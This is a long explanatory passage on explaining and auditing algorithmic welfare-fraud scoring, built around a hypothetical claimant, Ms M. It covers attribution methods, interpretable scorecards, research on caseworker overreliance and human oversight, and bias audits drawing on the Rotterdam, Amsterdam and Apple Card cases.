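Developers train real models on data with regular patterns, and nobody would deliberately build the vendor's rule. To test whether training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image collections. They changed each input by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution had correctly indicated the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, perhaps because those networks were quite simple, but no method did well on images.

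Attributions did better on the easier question of which inputs matter most overall. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) applied them to an interpretable model whose true ranking of inputs was known. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP ordered about 93 per cent of input pairs correctly. LIME ordered about 81 per cent correctly and identified only about six of the ten most important inputs, however many samples it used.

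An attribution can give a fair idea of what a model generally relies on and still be a poor guide to what a small change in the inputs would do. To find out what such a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly. If the output can never change faster than the input, their formula gives five queries a 92 per cent chance of detecting that a 5 per cent change in one input can shift the output by 1 per cent. Doing the same with ten inputs varied together takes roughly 20,000 queries, which is practical only for an auditor with access to the model.

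The theorems don't make Ms M's counterfactual false, but they matter to an overseer who tries to infer the agency's policy from explanations of individual cases.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. If an explanation matched a complex model completely, nobody would need the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, readers do not know which 10 per cent of the explanations to distrust. This is a good argument against methods such as LIME, which fit a second model to the first. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the agency has checked by running the model, because the counterfactual is accurate for the case tested, even though it does not explain the model's other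 behaviour.

Rudin's example of a misleading second model is a formula that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a way that the simpler formula could not reproduce.

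Complexity also causes practical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs. A judge who cannot see the formula may also not realise that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. At Ms M's agency, a caseworker who can read the whole formula sees that it leaves out phone calls and knows to look for them separately.

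Rudin argues that readable models can become more accurate because they help analysts notice and fix errors in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results, then correcting and reworking the data, improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

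### A scorecard and an additive model for the agency

The agency's formula is already close to what Rudin recommends. Multiplying every number by 20 turns it into a scorecard with whole-number points:

| Fact | Points | Ms M |
|---|---|---|
| Every claimant | 2 | 2 |
| Late income report | 4 | 4 |
| Change of address | 2 | 2 |
| Both of these | 6 | 6 |
| Lives alone | 1 | 1 |
| Total | Referral at 12 | 15 |

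A caseworker can read the reasons from the third column without choosing a reference case or running software. Ms M's late report and her move account for 12 of her 15 points. The second column shows how the agency treats everyone else, so a reader can work out that Mr K gets 2 points.

Creating a good scorecard from data takes more work than writing one down. Rounding the numbers in an ordinary model tends to make it inaccurate. The software that Rudin describes searches instead for the model that minimises

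share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of lines

If λ is 0.01, a line stays only if it reduces the error rate by at least 1 percentage point.

A scorecard with yes-or-no facts treats a report that is one day late like one that is a month late. An *additive model* avoids this by giving each input its own curve and adding up the results:

score = 0.10 + g₁(days late) + g₂(time since last move) + g₃(household)

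The agency could print the curves as a table:

| Input | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Days late | On time: 0; 1 to 5 days: 0.10; 6 to 10 days: 0.25; more than 10 days: 0.40 |
| Time since last move | Over a year: 0; 3 to 12 months: 0.10; under 3 months: 0.25 |
| Household | With others: 0; alone: 0.05 |

Ms M reported six days late, moved less than three months ago and lives alone, so she scores 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.65. If she had reported on time, her score would have fallen by the 0.25 in the table, to 0.40. In an additive model, then, the late report's attribution equals the effect of removing it, which is not true of the present formula. She can also see that reporting one day earlier would have given her 0.50, and can ask why the sixth day matters so much.

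However, separate curves cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs, such as the extra 0.30 in the present formula. Many programs therefore add a grid of values for each of a few pairs of inputs. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used program of this kind, appears in most of the recent accuracy comparisons.

### What happens to accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs. One example is a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produces false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS. This is good evidence that courts do not need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models in general, because experts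 designed COMPAS without machine learning. However, Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning was no better at predicting reoffending.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues made a larger comparison, using ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. They measured how often a model gave a random person who had had a heart attack a higher score than a random person who had not. The explainable boosting machine did so in 84.30 per cent of pairs, and the best model, a large model pretrained on other tables of data, did so in 84.40 per cent. Even ordinary logistic regression reached 84.05 per cent. Removing two inputs that partly gave away the diagnosis had already lowered every model's score by about 5 percentage points, over ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

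Broader benchmarks show a larger loss. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, including several about credit. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, and also measured how much lower the error of the best model on each dataset was:

| Model, tuned and combined | Elo score | Average error reduction from using the best model instead |
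|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

A gap of 277 points means the neural network should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 83 per cent of datasets, so the trade-off is not simply a myth. However, the benchmark runs every model on the data as they are, while Rudin expects analysts to study a readable model's results and then improve its inputs.

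The loss from using a simpler model also varies greatly between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the weakness of additive models to data in which many inputs act in combination, and finds these models competitive on small tables.

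The choice of interpretable model also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so an agency has to try several. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train. Developers may eventually use pretrained models to produce readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained model that estimates all the curves of an additive model in one pass.

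### Objections to simpler models

Lost accuracy also harms people. Suppose a complex model and a scorecard each refer 200 claims a month, and 120 of the complex model's referrals contain real errors, compared with 110 of the scorecard's. With the scorecard, the agency would investigate ten more blameless people each month, and they might well prefer the complex model even though nobody can read it. A readable model could make up for this if caseworkers used it to spot and clear mistaken referrals quickly, but the agency would have to measure whether they do.

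A model designed to be interpretable can also be hard to interpret in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that the grids for pairs of inputs are often so jagged that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each grid to a single smooth hill and reports accuracy similar to that of standard additive models on six benchmarks, approaching that of models with unrestricted pairs. Adding more hills improves accuracy, but they take longer to inspect.

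Simpler models are harder to substitute when the input is text or images. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree" and proposes dividing the work. A language model extracts facts from the documents, and a Bayesian network, a readable diagram of how the facts affect one another's probabilities, produces the conclusion. If the facts conflict, the network prompts the language model to recheck the documents. Leonelli illustrates the design with a decision on benefit eligibility but has not shown that it works, and says that turning text into reliable facts remains unsolved.

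Even a simple version would be better than letting the agency's assistant recommend whom to refer. The assistant could fill in a field such as "has the claimant reported her new address?", and a scorecard could use the answer. In Ms M's case, the search missed her phone call, so the assistant would have wrongly entered "no", but she could have seen that one entry and corrected it.

Vendors object that a readable model gives away their trade secrets. Rudin replies that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. Publication might also help people cheat. Rudin answers that a well-designed score improves only when the thing it measures improves. The agency's formula fails that standard, since a dishonest claimant can easily report on time. Keeping the formula secret would hide this weakness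 without fixing it. The agency could check some claims at random, because claimants can't avoid random checks by studying the formula.

A readable rule can still be unjust. A 1928 scorecard for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Toeslagen's scorecards, which gave points for nationality, were also easy to read. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, cautions that the rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement.

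Deleting the part of a readable model that seems to cause a disparity does not always fix it. In the heart attack study, at one threshold, the explainable boosting machine detected 89.0 per cent of past cases among men but only 75.4 per cent among women, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Deleting all the parts of the readable model that referred to sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Editing those parts and adjusting each sex's starting score reduced the gap to about 1 point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap to about 1 point too, so the fix did not require a readable model. The readable model did show that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

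### How to choose

1. If the inputs are a fixed list of facts that a caseworker understands, start with a scorecard or an additive model. If they are text or images, use a complex model to extract the facts and a readable rule to combine them, where this is accurate enough.

2. Ask for a comparison before buying anything complex. Rudin proposes banning complex models from certain consequential decisions where an equally accurate interpretable one exists or, failing that, making organisations report how accurate the interpretable ones are. An agency can put both conditions in its contracts without waiting for a law.

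3. Compare the models on recent claims that neither has seen, at the threshold the agency will use. Count the people wrongly referred and the errors missed, in total and for each group. Decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did.

4. Give caseworkers the printed model and ten files. If they cannot calculate the scores and say what would have changed them, the model is too complicated to count as interpretable.

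5. Choose the complex model only if its extra accuracy prevents more harm than its unexplained mistakes are likely to cause. Build in limits, such as a rule that a punctual report can never raise a score, and state them with every explanation. Let auditors query the model as often as they need.

6. Before using a readable rule, ask whether the agency would be willing to print it in the letter to Ms M. If managers would be embarrassed to do so, they should change the rule, because a more complex model might treat her the same way without anyone noticing.

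## Putting explanations in front of an overseer

A readable scorecard or a well-tested explanation helps Ms M only if her caseworker uses it to notice a problem with the referral. Experiments give little support to the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight. TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists this belief among common assumptions about such systems.

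### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, adds that people also over-rely on a system when they hand it decisions it should not make.

To measure either, the agency has to find out later which referrals were right. Suppose full investigations show that 120 of the month's 200 referred claims contained an error and 80, including Ms M's, did not. A caseworker accepts a referral by cutting the benefit and rejects it by clearing the claimant. The table compares what caseworkers might do with the score alone and with an explanation added.

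| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right referrals rejected | 12 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong referrals accepted | 48 of 80 | 54 of 80 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 67.5% |
| Correct decisions | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

Here the explanation has made caseworkers more willing to accept both correct and incorrect referrals. They catch six more real errors but also wrongly cut six more people's benefits, so their accuracy stays at 70 per cent. An agency that tracked only accuracy would miss this effect.

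### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some versions of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and others used eight features.

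People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though most people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it. When the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, people who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

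The likely reason is information overload, since the numbers on the screen seem to have distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms nearly eliminated the difference. The participants were members of the public, so caseworkers might behave differently. The researchers had found the trap by reading the formula, so a readable model may be more useful to an auditor looking for weaknesses than to a caseworker working through a queue.

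In many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI and people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88 per cent.

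On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as in the agency's table. Expert-written explanations did no better overall than showing only the AI's confidence. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered much more. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 and the two together 90. On fake hotel reviews,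 the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 55 and the two together only 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI's advice.

By that reasoning, Ms M's caseworker needed to read her whole file, because the summary contained little that could show that the referral was wrong.

The most recent results are slightly more encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. They found the same overall pattern, but people gained more from the AI in experiments where it explained itself. The researchers warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways. People can also improve on their unaided performance by more often following a system that is better than they are, without catching any more of its mistakes.

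### Doctors, recruiters and language models

Professional training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest, although they were free to ignore the advice.

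Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving readers reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A deployed system might make fewer mistakes, but its users would then have even less reason to expect them.

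Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors using a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

The closest match to the agency's table is *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested AI advice on tutoring decisions. It found that written reasoning made people less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. In most conditions, people with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time. Novices followed the AI's advice more than experts did.

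Wrong advice in hiring may be discriminatory. In an experiment reported by EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice. According to *BiasLab* (2026), they picked the candidates a racially biased AI favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, but chose equally across groups without advice.

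### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that evidence of this kind undermines the common regulatory approach of requiring human oversight. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. In Green's view, most people cannot provide the protection these policies promise. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes.

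Green also thinks the policies do harm, because an official's signature makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the person with the least power over it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing. It upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the tool. Green replies that a tool that may not change any decision has no purpose.

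Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green does not propose removing people from these decisions.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Children in these families went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated no more families overall. A broader index of harm also fell, but the drop was only just statistically significant.

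The workers knew which kinds of information went into the score but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. They also had the current allegation, which the model lacked and which someone read aloud before the team looked at the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew attention to other information, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, although they could not test this directly because the algorithm alone did not make decisions for any group of children.

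The trial shows that human oversight can work, so Green's first objection is too strong as a general rule. But the county tested the arrangement before extending it to everyone, which is close to what Green recommends. Its success is weak evidence that oversight would work in an agency where one caseworker reads an AI summary alone.

Others have tried to specify when oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for conditions in the system's design, the overseer and the workplace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Ms M's caseworker could change the outcome but did not know enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of protection among several, since it cannot address every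 risk. Even a perfect caseworker, for example, could not make it fair to refer people for having left a violent partner. Treating oversight this way partly answers Green's second objection, provided that managers maintain the other layers.

### What to change on the caseworker's screen

The agency could ask caseworkers to record a judgement before they see the score. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before seeing the model. Seeing the model's formula then no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Green cites other studies in which judging first improved decisions.

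A first judgement also makes deference measurable, and *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses one to separate real influence from mere agreement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated the *weight of advice*:

|final judgement − first judgement| / |advice − first judgement|

If a caseworker first estimates the chance of an error in Ms M's claim at 0.30, sees the score of 0.75 and moves to 0.60, the weight is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67. A weight of 1 would mean adopting the model's figure. At the agency, though, the referral is already advice, because caseworkers know the model picked every file they receive. Mixing in some randomly chosen files would make the first judgement more independent.

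Another option is to show evidence instead of reasons. For Ms M, that would mean the late report, the address record and any note about her move, with links to the originals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, offers some indirect support for this. It reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Evidence can also mislead if the assistant chooses it. A list of 12 documents would have omitted the phone call, as the summary did.

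Evidence that it helps to show people the AI's uncertainty is mixed. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but no group saw the advice without the confidence, so the experiments can't show whether it helped. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit across studies. Bansal and colleagues also showed people the argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but did not become more accurate overall. A specific warning, like the one about the odd apartment, is probably more useful than a percentage. Ms M's caseworker, for example, needed to read "This summary covers 12 of 31 documents".

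The agency can also plant known errors, as the medical researchers did, by adding test files in which the referral is plainly wrong. This is the most direct way to measure overreliance, because the agency knows the right answer beforehand. It is less clear whether the tests make staff more careful, since the doctors' trial measured only the damage done by wrong advice. The test files should describe invented people, and the software must block any payment change that results from them. Staff should know that the agency runs these tests, but not which files are tests.

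Limiting caseload seems the most obvious remedy but has the least direct evidence. *AI Knows Best?* leaves open whether overloaded teachers would skip the explanations, and its participants spent more time on tasks with AI help than without it. Still, if a proper review takes 45 minutes, 200 referrals need 150 hours. An agency that allows 50 hours gives its caseworkers 15 minutes per file, which is too little for a proper review even with an explanation.

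### A caseworker who approves 198 of 200 referrals

Suppose the log shows that one caseworker handled 200 referrals over four months and cut the benefit in 198 of them. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the caseworker rejected, is 1 per cent. This rate doesn't show how many of the decisions were correct, although it looks like rubber-stamping. If 198 of the referrals were right and the caseworker cleared the other two people, every decision was correct. If only 120 were right, at least 78 of the cuts were wrong.

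Setting a minimum override rate would therefore be a mistake. A caseworker told to reject one referral in ten could meet the target by clearing the wrong people. Green points out that American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides, which makes agreeing easier. Ms M's agency should ask caseworkers for reasons whether they agree with the tool or override it.

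The rest of the log, together with two tests, can narrow down the possibilities:

| What the agency checks | Result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by colleagues, with files assigned at random | 150 of 200 on average | The colleagues clear too many people |
| Typical time per file | 4 minutes | The caseworker read the files outside the system |
| Documents opened | Only the summary in 171 cases | The summary contained everything relevant |
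| Planted errors caught | 3 of 20; colleagues caught 15 on average | The caseworker had too little time |
| Second review of 40 of the 198 approvals, without the score or the first decision | 16 claims had no real error | The second reviewer had newer information |

Time per case is a crude measure. Bansal and colleagues discarded participants who typically took less than two seconds per review or gave the same answer every time, but these rules catch only the most careless. Ms M's caseworker, who spent 21 minutes on a single summary, would have passed most such checks. The agency should time a few careful reviews to learn how long a review plausibly takes, and then examine time and documents together.

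The planted errors are the strongest evidence about how the caseworker works. Catching 3 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of between about 3 and 38 per cent. If there had been only five planted errors and the caseworker had caught one, the range would have been from under 1 to 72 per cent. The agency therefore needs enough test files before it draws conclusions about one person.

The second review measures the harm to claimants. If 16 of 40 randomly chosen approvals were wrong, the error rate for all 198 is probably between 25 and 55 per cent, or roughly 50 to 110 people. They may have lost money they were entitled to, so the agency should reopen all 198 cases, not only the 16.

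Together, these results make it very likely that the caseworker's approval adds almost no protection. The agency should not describe that approval as meaningful review, whichever legal test applies. The results do not prove that any particular cut was wrong, so Ms M still needs someone to read her file.

They also don't show that the caseworker was careless. If a manager allowed five minutes per file, or the screen displayed only the summary, another person in the same job might well have done the same. The agency can test this by planting 20 new errors and giving the caseworker 45 minutes per file and access to the full documents. If the caseworker now catches 15, the working conditions were mainly at fault, and the managers who set them should answer for the wrongful cuts.

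## Checking the log for patterns that single explanations miss

Even a careful caseworker sees only one case at a time, as does anyone reading an explanation of one person's score. If a system treats a group unfairly, this may become visible only when someone examines thousands of its recommendations together.

### Accurate letters and unequal treatment

Suppose Ms M belongs to an ethnic minority that makes up 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 claimants. After investigators finish the month's 200 referrals, an auditor counts how many involved fraud rather than an honest mistake or no error.

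| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Referred | 80 (4%) | 120 (1.5%) |
| Fraud found | 12 (15% of referrals) | 36 (30% of referrals) |
| No fraud found | 68 | 84 |

Members of the minority were 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation, and those investigations were half as likely to find fraud. Yet the agency could send all 200 people the same truthful explanation, that they had reported late and moved. It could recalculate every score and check every counterfactual without finding a mistake. A test that changed only a claimant's ethnicity, like the name swaps used to test language models, would also find nothing, because ethnicity is not an input to the formula.

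The auditor therefore has to compare how common each input is in each group. Suppose a tenth of each group reported late, but 40 per cent of the minority had moved, compared with 15 per cent of everyone else. A tenth of the people who had moved also reported late, 80 of 800 in the minority and 120 of 1,200 among the rest. The difference in how many people had moved then accounts for the whole gap in referrals. The lower fraud rate suggests that a change of address is also weaker evidence of fraud for the minority, whose members may move often because they can only get short leases.

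There are other possible explanations. If the tax office's software matches the minority's names badly, some of the recorded moves may never have happened. Investigators may call an omission fraud in one group and a mistake in the other, or miss the kinds of fraud that are more common in the minority. The late report could also be the weaker evidence, for instance if the online portal is hard to use in a second language. The 200 cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because everyone referred had both features.

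If the agency stopped using the change of address, it could pick 200 people at random from the 1,000 who reported late. It would then refer about 2 per cent of each group. Nobody knows how much fraud this would uncover, because the model has never referred someone who reported late but had not moved.

### Running the audit

The auditor needs a row for every claimant, with the inputs, score, model version, threshold and any exclusion. If the log covered only referrals, it would show 80 people from the minority and 120 others, and a reader might conclude that the model favoured the minority. With the records of the 9,800 people whom the agency did not refer, the auditor can calculate that it referred 4 per cent of the minority and 1.5 per cent of the others, and can find the share of each group that had moved.

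For everyone investigated, the log should also record what prompted the investigation (the model, a tip-off or a random check), how thorough it was, what it found and whether an appeal reversed the finding. Investigators need a written definition of fraud, or the auditor may end up measuring differences between investigators.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should choose the groups, the measures and the size of gap that requires action. Among 20 groups tested at the usual 5 per cent level, about one would appear to be treated differently by chance alone. The auditor should then compare referral rates and fraud rates across the groups, and repeat the comparison among people with the same inputs. At Ms M's agency, the gap in referrals disappears in the second comparison because the formula refers everyone who reported late and moved. This shows that the gap comes from the choice of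 inputs, but it doesn't show that the choice was fair.

The 15-point difference in fraud rates has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 26 points, so it is probably real but could be small. A group with only four referrals and no fraud could still have a true rate as high as 60 per cent. To get larger numbers, the auditor can combine several months if the model version stayed the same, but should count each person once, since the agency scores mostly the same claimants every month. Merging small groups also helps, though it can hide a problem that affects only some of them, such as women in the minority. If the numbers are still too small, someone should read the files.

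### The fraud that nobody looked for

The agency knows about fraud only among the 200 people it investigated. To learn about the others, it has to investigate a random sample of them. Suppose it checks 400 unreferred claimants from each group and finds that 20 in each sample, or 5 per cent, committed fraud. Adding the cases it already knew about, it can estimate that about 5.4 per cent of each group committed fraud. A higher fraud rate would then not explain why the model refers the minority more often, although with samples this size the true rates could still differ by about 3 percentage points.

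Without the random checks, the minority would appear more prone to fraud in the agency's records. It makes up a fifth of claimants but accounts for a quarter of the known frauds (12 of 48), only because the agency investigated more of its members. A model trained on those records could learn that the minority is riskier and refer even more of its members.

Random checks would burden about 760 people who have committed no fraud, out of the 800 checked. The agency can spread the checks over a year and review documents instead of visiting homes.

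### The trait that the log leaves out

Ms M's decision record does not include her ethnicity. The agency has good reason to keep ethnicity data from the model and the caseworkers, but the auditor needed it to draw up the first table. The GDPR bans the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, unless an exception applies.

The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems. The European Union explained that deployers can cause bias too, and that biased risk scores can keep some groups from getting public services. The exception already applies so that providers can look for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

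*Art. 4a AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, sets strict conditions. The agency may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and it must record why. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, and give no other party access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a allows deployers to test for bias but does not require them to.

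The agency could store ethnicity in a separate table, link it to the score log by case number for the audit, and keep only the resulting counts. The ban on access by other parties makes an outside audit harder, because the auditor may have to send its tests to the agency and receive only totals. Claimants may also refuse to tell a fraud-detection agency their ethnicity, especially after Toeslagen used nationality against parents. The agency should make the question voluntary, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. An audit can start with sex, age and nationality, which are not special categories and fall under the ordinary rules of the GDPR.

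### Apple Card and Rotterdam

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the inquiry that followed. The department regulates Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, so it could obtain several thousand pages of records and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Using regression, which compares people while holding other factors constant, it found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. For every person who had complained to the department, the bank also identified lawful factors behind its decision, such as income, debt and missed payments.

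The bank's records were evidently good enough to explain individual decisions. But the department did not publish the regression's figures or its method of identifying women, so outsiders cannot check the result. Ms M's agency would also pass a test that compares people with equivalent characteristics. The department warned that credit histories reflect past discrimination. Some couples who shared their finances had different credit profiles because only one spouse was named on the mortgage. The department also criticised the bank for leaving customers confused, because the law required reasons only for refusals and the bank had made people wait six months to appeal.

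Reporters had to work much harder for access in Rotterdam, which scored about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the trained model, as they explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the source code of some charts.

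The reporters had the model and the data, so they could run their own tests. They compared the scores of real men and women, then made two copies of the data, one with everyone male and one with everyone female. Women's real scores were 0.01 higher on average, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only sex changed, because other characteristics had partly hidden the effect. An audit should therefore make both comparisons, since at Ms M's agency only the comparison of real scores would reveal anything. When the reporters changed all the language inputs together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

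Braun and colleagues did not have the results of fraud investigations, so they could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. But they found that the training data represented the city's claimants poorly. About half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. Age was the model's most important input, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. The city's code included a test for bias, but the city said it never used it. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already paused the model in 2021, after auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

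### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine that selected welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out sex, nationality and age. One of the model's 15 inputs was the number of addresses an applicant had on file.

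The city gave reporters the model and code, but the GDPR barred it from sharing data on the people scored. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the split between training and test data. An agency should log that split along with the model version.

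The reporters used the totals to calculate four measures of fairness, which they set out in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The table gives these measures for both cases. The agency's last figure is based on the random checks.

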